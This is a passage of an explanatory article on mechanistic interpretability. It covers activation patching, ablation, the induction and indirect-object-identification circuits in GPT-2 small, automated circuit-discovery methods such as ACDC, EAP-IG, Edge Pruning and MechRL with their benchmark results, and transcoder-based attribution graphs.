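# Finding, displaying and comparing circuits across many trained neural networks

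## What is a circuit in a trained transformer, and how is one tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. People design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of weights without recording what they are for. Researchers try to work that out from the trained network. Much of their work concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out one identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence.

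Most published circuit descriptions cover a single model. But language models come in many sizes and from many developers, and training the same design twice produces two networks with different weights. The value of a circuit description depends a good deal on whether the circuit also exists in those other networks. To find out, researchers have to locate circuits in many networks and compare them, which requires a working idea of what a circuit is and what counts as evidence for one.

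### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, which add to it rather than replacing it. At any depth, the vector at a token position is therefore the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and components affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

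A layer contains attention heads and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at every position up to that point, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights are what people mean when they say that a head "attends to" a token. The head then reads from the attended positions and writes the result into the residual stream at its own position:

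output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to it. The query and key matrices determine A, while W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues therefore analyse where a head attends separately from what it writes. An MLP block applies a nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

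This architecture can be represented as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks. An edge connects two components when the output of one is part of the input to the other. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so it has a possible edge from every component in the layers below it, and the complete graph is dense. A circuit is a subgraph that by itself recovers most of the network's performance on one task.

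The meaning of "circuit" has shifted a little since Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the term for image-recognition networks in *Zoom In*. In that paper, nodes were features, meaning directions in activation space such as a detector for curves, and edges were the weights between features. Work on language models has mostly used whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the current definition is operational. The circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, select edges and measure performance.

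### Activation patching

Activation patching is the basic experiment for testing whether a component matters. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output (its activation) with the output the same component produced on a different prompt, and measures how the model's answer changes.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of 3.0 makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John", and a difference of zero makes them equally likely.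 Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Patching takes three runs. In the clean run the model processes the sentence above while the researcher stores its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0. The corrupted run uses a sentence that differs only in the detail under study: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", but the researcher still measures "Mary" minus "John" and gets −1.0. For the patched run the model processes the corrupted sentence again, except that the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with its stored clean value and lets all later layers compute from there as usual. If the logit difference comes out at 2.0, that head has restored

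(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

of the gap between the two runs. In practice researchers average over many sentence pairs.

A score of 0 means the model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt, and 1 means it behaves as it does on the clean one. Scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. In the example, a patched difference of 4.0 would give 1.25 and one of −2.0 would give −0.25. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that the denominator can come close to zero when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, which makes the score very large and hard to interpret. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) still recommends the logit difference over other measures, partly because it can detect components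 that push against the right answer.

Patching also works in the opposite direction. Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted value into a clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". A head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates only when it receives both words. Noising finds every part of the circuit, because corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron, because if the head is restored while "Peace" remains corrupted, the neuron still lacks one of its two inputs.

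Redundancy has the opposite effect. If two pathways can each produce the answer, restoring either one recovers it, but corrupting (noising) only one makes no difference because the other still works. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither pathway mattered.

Neither kind of test shows which later component used the patched output. Path patching does, by changing the output only along a chosen route, such as the input to one later head, and so it tests edges. A single successful patch of any kind is weak evidence, because the inserted value may not fit the context around it and the behaviour may depend on something spread over many activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds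 on examples kept out of the search.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation means removing the contribution of a component or an edge. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resampling ablation replaces the output with the component's activation on another input.

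The reference set for mean ablation has to be chosen carefully. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would erase which names appear but preserve the fact that one name appears twice, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. The model uses that repetition to do the task, so Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of ablation can change the circuit a researcher recovers, even for the same model and task.

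Researchers can also use ablation to test a circuit on its own. They ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remaining performance matches the full model's, which is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported that their proposed circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, because its average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. However, they ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running. When they removed all MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

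There is no agreed threshold for how faithful a circuit must be. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They advise comparing any circuit's score with that of an equal number of randomly chosen components, since a large enough random subgraph may also do fairly well. A test that keeps only the circuit's selected edges intact is stricter than one that keeps every outgoing edge of its nodes, and many published scores come from the less strict version.

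### The induction circuit

The simplest well-understood circuit in language models continues repeated sequences. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and used the weights to work out how it operates.

Completing "cat sat … cat" with "sat" takes two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and writes information about that token into the residual stream. The stream at the first "sat" then contains the information that the preceding token was "cat". In the later layer, an induction head at the second "cat" has a query that matches keys containing this information, so it attends to the first "sat" and copies it, which raises the logit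 of "sat". The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, and in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, one-layer models did not develop induction heads.

This mechanism is much harder to read off the weights in large models with MLP blocks, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour instead. The model is given a repeated sequence of random tokens, which prevents it from relying on familiar phrases. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of that attended token (copying). The test takes little compute and has the same form in any transformer, which makes induction heads convenient for comparing models. However, it doesn't check whether a previous-token head feeds the head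 being tested.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI is larger, with 26 heads in seven classes. It finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The table shows how this works on the example sentence with Mary and John.

| Class of head | Position where it acts | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
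| Previous-token | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by the induction route |
| S-inhibition | Last token | Second "John" | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
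| Name mover | Last token | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last token | Names, as name movers do | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Last token | Varies from head to head | Takes over copying if the name movers are missing |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching. Three heads in the late layers, the name movers, raised the logit difference directly and gave 59% of their attention to the correct name on average. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's output matrices and counted how often the same name was among the top five predictions. The name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. Four S-inhibition heads control where the name movers attend, mainly by passing on the position of the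 first "John" and less by passing on the name itself. The induction heads help to supply that position, which is a different job from predicting the next token of a repeated sequence. A head that passes the standard induction test can therefore serve another purpose in another circuit.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little directly before, had begun to copy the name. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

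A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still omit half of what the model has available, so Wang and colleagues added two criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to remain similar after the researcher removes the same heads from both. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a real difference in at least one such test. All 26 heads met the minimality requirement, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did well on completeness when heads were removed at random or by whole class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Ranking by faithfulness alone would also have favored a worse explanation, a smaller circuit without backup or negative heads. This circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's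 logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

A successful prediction is better evidence that the account is at least partly right. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle of the passage, such as "Mary had a good day", so that Mary's name also occurs twice before John hands over the milk. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a mention of John instead, in control passages of the same length, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

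### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. They had seen curve detectors in four image-recognition networks with different designs, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while weak universality holds only that common principles underlie the solutions, which each model implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, adds that under weak universality the specific circuits can change with the random seed, the training settings and the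 architecture. Barez and colleagues use the terms differently, reserving the strong form for models whose internal representations converge.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes four ways in which two networks can agree. They can agree in their outputs, in the steps of their algorithm, in the information their representations hold, or in having individual components that do the same specialised work. Agreement in outputs does not establish agreement in the steps, so evidence from comparing models that differ in size, family or training run has to be interpreted according to the kind of agreement that was tested.

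Research strategy depends heavily on how far universality holds. Olah and colleagues draw an analogy with anatomy, and doubt that anyone would seriously study more than humans and a couple of domestic animals if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. Without universality, they would have to study every model from scratch, and Chughtai and colleagues conclude that effort should then move from small models to automated methods that work directly on the models people care about. If only the weak form held, the account of GPT-2 small would suggest which kinds of head to look for in another model, but researchers would still have to find those heads and run the patching experiments again.

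## How do automated methods find a circuit?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observe that most such studies follow the same routine. The researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out, and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into heads and MLP blocks. Then they patch repeatedly until they have removed every part the behaviour doesn't depend on.

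The last step takes most of the time because there are so many edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small, partly because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Automated methods do this search and return a list of edges, but a researcher still has to work out what the components do.

To remove an edge, the methods below replace what it carries with its value from a corrupted prompt.

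### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues' own algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests edges one at a time and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start with the complete graph, at the output node.
3. Remove one edge leading into that node and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Compare the result with the full model's output. If the gap between them has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
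5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back, until the search reaches the input.

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If G is the full model and H is what remains of the graph, ACDC deletes an edge when

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

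A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. Each comparison uses the partly pruned graph, so the decision about one edge depends on which edges have already been removed. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, visiting the edges in a different order changed the results.

ACDC did very well on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, because deleting a head that lowers the right answer's score looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it kept them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled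 from programs with a tool called Tracr, so they knew the correct circuits in advance. ACDC did poorly on both with corrupted activations, but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros.

Every test in step 3 requires a run of the model, so the running time grows with the number of edges. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) timed ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small. It took 5.2 hours on one H100 GPU with 200 example sentences and 11.3 hours with 400. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, the same kind of graph has 3.9 million edges, too many for ACDC to be practical.

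### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the separate run for each edge by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, gives the gradient for every edge at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then estimates the effect of corrupting each edge:

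score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

For each prompt pair, EAP runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, then makes a single backward pass from the metric. It uses these passes to score every edge and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The number of passes does not depend on how many edges the model has. Bhaskar and colleagues found that EAP took 21 seconds and ACDC took 5.2 hours on the same 200 sentences.

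The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one. Syed and colleagues checked this on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak relation between the estimates and the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched the circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Large errors in individual scores matter little to a ranking if the important edges still come out near the top. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard. They got even better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, and they recommend this combination.

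### Averaging the gradient: EAP-IG

EAP fails when the metric is flat around the clean activation. Suppose an edge carries a single number x that completely determines the metric, min(x, 1), which is flat above x = 1. The clean value is x = 3 and the corrupted value is x = 0. Corrupting the edge changes the metric from 1 to 0, a true change of −1. But the gradient at x = 3 is 0, so EAP estimates a change of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and ranks the edge as irrelevant.

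Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at both x = 1.5 and x = 2.5. The average is 1/3, so the estimate is 1/3 × (0 − 3) = −1, which is correct.

The match is exact only because these three points divide the range conveniently. Hanna and colleagues' formula takes m evenly spaced points that include the clean end:

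score = (corrupted − clean activation) · (1/m) Σₖ gradient at [corrupted input + (k/m)(clean input − corrupted input)], for k = 1 to m

They use m = 5. If x moves in proportion to the input, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 1/5 × (−3) = −0.6. This is too small in magnitude, but it is no longer zero, so the method can detect the edge.

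The blending happens in the input embeddings, so each step needs only one run to cover every edge, and the method takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP. A variant called EAP-IG-activations blends the outputs of components instead, and its compute also grows with the number of layers. Averaging also allows KL divergence as the metric, because the gradients at blended inputs are not zero. At the clean input, the divergence from the clean output is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

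On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb such as "are". EAP's circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP selected many heads without any of their inputs. EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, an edge the task depends on. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

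Hanna and colleagues looked for the reason behind the improvement. EAP-IG's scores correlated better than EAP's with exact patching scores on every task, but its errors were not consistently smaller. In the lists of top-ranked edges, EAP-IG generally agreed better with exact patching only for the first 50 or so edges.

### Edge Pruning

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately, so they can overlook redundant pathways, as noising does. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, chooses all the edges together by training. It gives every edge a mask value z between 0 and 1, and each component i receives a mixture:

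input to i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ × output of j + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × corrupted output of j]

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce both the KL divergence from the full model and a penalty for keeping more edges than a target number. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask for each component, which can switch off all its outgoing edges at once, because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching small circuits. The method needs more memory than ordinary training because each component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, which the software has to store separately instead of as one residual stream.

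Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI sentences built from 30 templates, with each method removing 96.6% of the edges. They did not include EAP-IG.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

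Edge Pruning's running time barely increased because it used the same number of training steps in both cases. Its advantage was much smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template.

It is also the only one of the three that Bhaskar and colleagues ran on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges, 0.03% of the total, solved 79.25% of the problems, against 82% for the full model. A circuit of that size is still hard to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answers.

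### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these papers tested its method on its own choice of prompts and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track has four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
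- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a challenge set

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task. For example, GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, so it is used only for IOI. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and a private test set guards against methods tuned to the public prompts.

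MIB defines faithfulness as the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers, where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model. It measures this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits always had twice the model's logit difference, the CPR would be 2 and the CMD would be 1. A circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model if it leaves out components that reduce the difference, such as IOI's negative name movers. CPR is therefore useful for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD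 for finding a circuit that behaves like the model.

The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs had the best average on both measures. Methods that select whole components did much worse, since including a component means including all its outgoing edges. Patching every edge exactly was too slow for the larger models. Even where it was possible, it did not always score best. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to use fewer examples for it and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

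Later in 2025 a shared task invited other researchers to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another kept EAP-IG's scores but selected edges differently. It recomputed the scores on resampled training data and discarded edges that switched between helping and hurting. The table gives the results on IOI for the two smallest models.

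| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

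Averaging performed best on CPR, while improved edge selection did so on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, and they did not compare how much compute the methods need.

EAP-IG's advantage over plain EAP depended on the variant when Mueller and colleagues tested the methods on a model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They scored each method on how well it separated the circuit's true edges from the rest (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Plain EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG on inputs scored 0.71, and EAP-IG on activations scored 0.81. The original ranking, in which EAP-IG came first, also left out ACDC and Edge Pruning. It did include uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask as Edge Pruning does. That method came close to EAP-IG on IOI but needed too much memory for the larger models.

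EAP-IG takes little compute, which is a strong reason to use it for repeating one search on dozens of models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends it as the default.

### Results from 2026

Several newer methods have roughly matched the older ones. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) recovers the known IOI circuit better than its baselines but does worse than ACDC on the greater-than task. The method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds more repeatable circuits than EAP-IG, but they are not consistently more faithful.

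*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) achieves the largest increase in CPR by learning its importance scores over thousands of backward passes. One configuration scored between 4.0 and 8.3 on eight tasks, compared with about 0.26 for random scores. A CPR of 8 means that the circuits' logit difference, averaged across sizes, is eight times the full model's. Such circuits contain components that favour the right answer, but they poorly describe what the model does.

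*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) criticises CPR for rewarding this overshoot. It also notes that both MIB measures weight every part of the size range equally, so circuits with 1–2% of the components count no more than circuits with 50–51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size below 2% would therefore lose only about 0.02 on CMD, even though Hanna and colleagues set out to find circuits with 1–2% of the edges. A study that uses EAP-IG to save compute should check the faithfulness of the small circuits it interprets, and not rely on the method's average over all sizes.

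Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, deals with backup components. When they scored the groups of heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by ordinary noising, the backup name movers came out ahead of the primary ones, 0.74 to 0.14. They then held some of the later components at their clean values so that backups could not take over. The primaries now led by 1.16 to 0.60. JuntaLearner builds this into a search:

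1. Draw random sets of components, favouring those with higher learned scores.
2. Patch each set while holding a random selection of later components fixed.
3. Raise the scores of components in sets that have large effects.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, and rank the components by the gradients recorded along the way.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it on attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Over five tasks it beat EAP-IG and Matryoshka attribution on two measures. The first is how much of the task performance is lost when they remove the circuit, and the second subtracts the average damage to other tasks from that loss. On MIB's public test set it also beat Matryoshka attribution's published circuits on CMD.

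Researchers still use ACDC even though it requires a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size. The largest of the five has 1.4 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as GPT-2 small.

### MechRL

All these methods start from nothing for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, asks whether a program can learn how to search and then reuse that skill. MechRL trains a policy, which is a neural network that chooses actions, by reinforcement learning on GPT-2 small. Each search begins with EAP-IG, which narrows the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The policy takes in each edge's score, layer and type, along with the circuit's current faithfulness. It can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut everything leaving one component, or stop. After each cut, one run of GPT-2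 small measures the new faithfulness, and the policy's reward is the change in

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left out of K = 3,000, f is the faithfulness and τ is here the target for it. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target, and Khadka sets λ high enough that the policy can rarely afford to miss it.

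The twelve training behaviours are four variants each of IOI, greater-than and completing Python documentation. Khadka then applied the trained policy to seven new behaviours, including acronyms, simple syllogisms and capital cities. Without further training, it found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997 for gendered pronouns, but for simple syllogisms it needed 1,175 edges to reach 0.826. After eighty more rounds of training on the syllogisms, it found a circuit of 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.920. Even after 200 rounds, policies trained from scratch kept circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as those of the pretrained policy, which is good evidence that some general skill carried over.

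Khadka also compared the smallest circuits that the policy, ACDC and EAP-IG could each find with a faithfulness of about 0.9 or more. The table shows five of the ten behaviours, with the number of model runs in brackets. EAP-IG has no run count because it selects edges from scores it has already computed.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (in training) | 211 edges (11,918) | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges (2,528) |
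| Greater-than (in training) | 84 edges (4,383) | 100 edges | 464 edges (2,529) |
| Subject–verb agreement (new) | 163 edges (6,590) | 700 edges | 440 edges (2,539) |
| Acronyms (new) | 103 edges (3,401) | 100 edges | 445 edges (2,427) |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 edges (7,682) | Target not reached | 290 edges (2,446) |

ACDC found a smaller circuit than MechRL for nine of the ten behaviours, and on the tenth, capital cities, it never reached the target. MechRL's reported run counts are lower than ACDC's, but those for new behaviours leave out the eighty extra rounds, which took about 40,000 runs each, twice as many as ACDC's longest search. The original training took about 600,000 more, and Khadka does not claim that MechRL saves runs overall.

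The transfer is only across tasks, since every experiment used GPT-2 small. The policy scores edges individually, so in principle it could be applied to a graph of a different size, but Khadka regards larger models as a separate problem because they have so many more edges. Even in GPT-2 small, the initial narrowing to 3,000 edges was too strict for induction. Khadka had to leave that task out because a faithful circuit was possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges, half of the whole graph.

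## How are circuits traced through learned features?

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block takes part in almost everything a model does, so finding one in a circuit gives little idea of what it does there. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds circuits from features learned by an auxiliary network. Each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

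### Why not use heads and neurons?

An MLP block can be divided into neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Attention heads have a similar problem. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to imitate one attention layer of an 18-layer model, using features that could each combine several heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They describe this work as preliminary, but it fits with *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which found a connection between features in ordinary GPT-2 that ran through more than forty heads.

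### Transcoders

A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP block. It receives the same input x as the block and computes

a = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each number in a is the activation of one feature, and ŷ is the estimate of the block's output y. Training reduces the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² while keeping most activations at zero. There are often at least 32 times as many features as numbers in x, so each feature can be specialised. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary (the full set of features) for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely.

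Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn features, but they reconstruct their own input, so they describe what the model represents at one point. A transcoder also describes how the MLP turns its input into its output.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes only to the output of the block it imitates. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimate for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from every layer k up to ℓ:

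ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) aₖ

Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) shortens circuits in which several layers repeat the same step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' PLT graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with PLTs to 2.3 with the CLT. However, the PLT graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and if the original model does this, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

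Neither kind is a perfect substitute for the MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of cases. This excludes easy tokens, which the model predicted with at least 80% confidence.

Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders are better than neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons with small activations set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and that replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders changes its output more than replacing them with sparse sets of neurons.

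### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

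The researchers run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token. They also store the attention weights and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream before a component reads it. They then freeze both at their stored values. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its contribution to the second.

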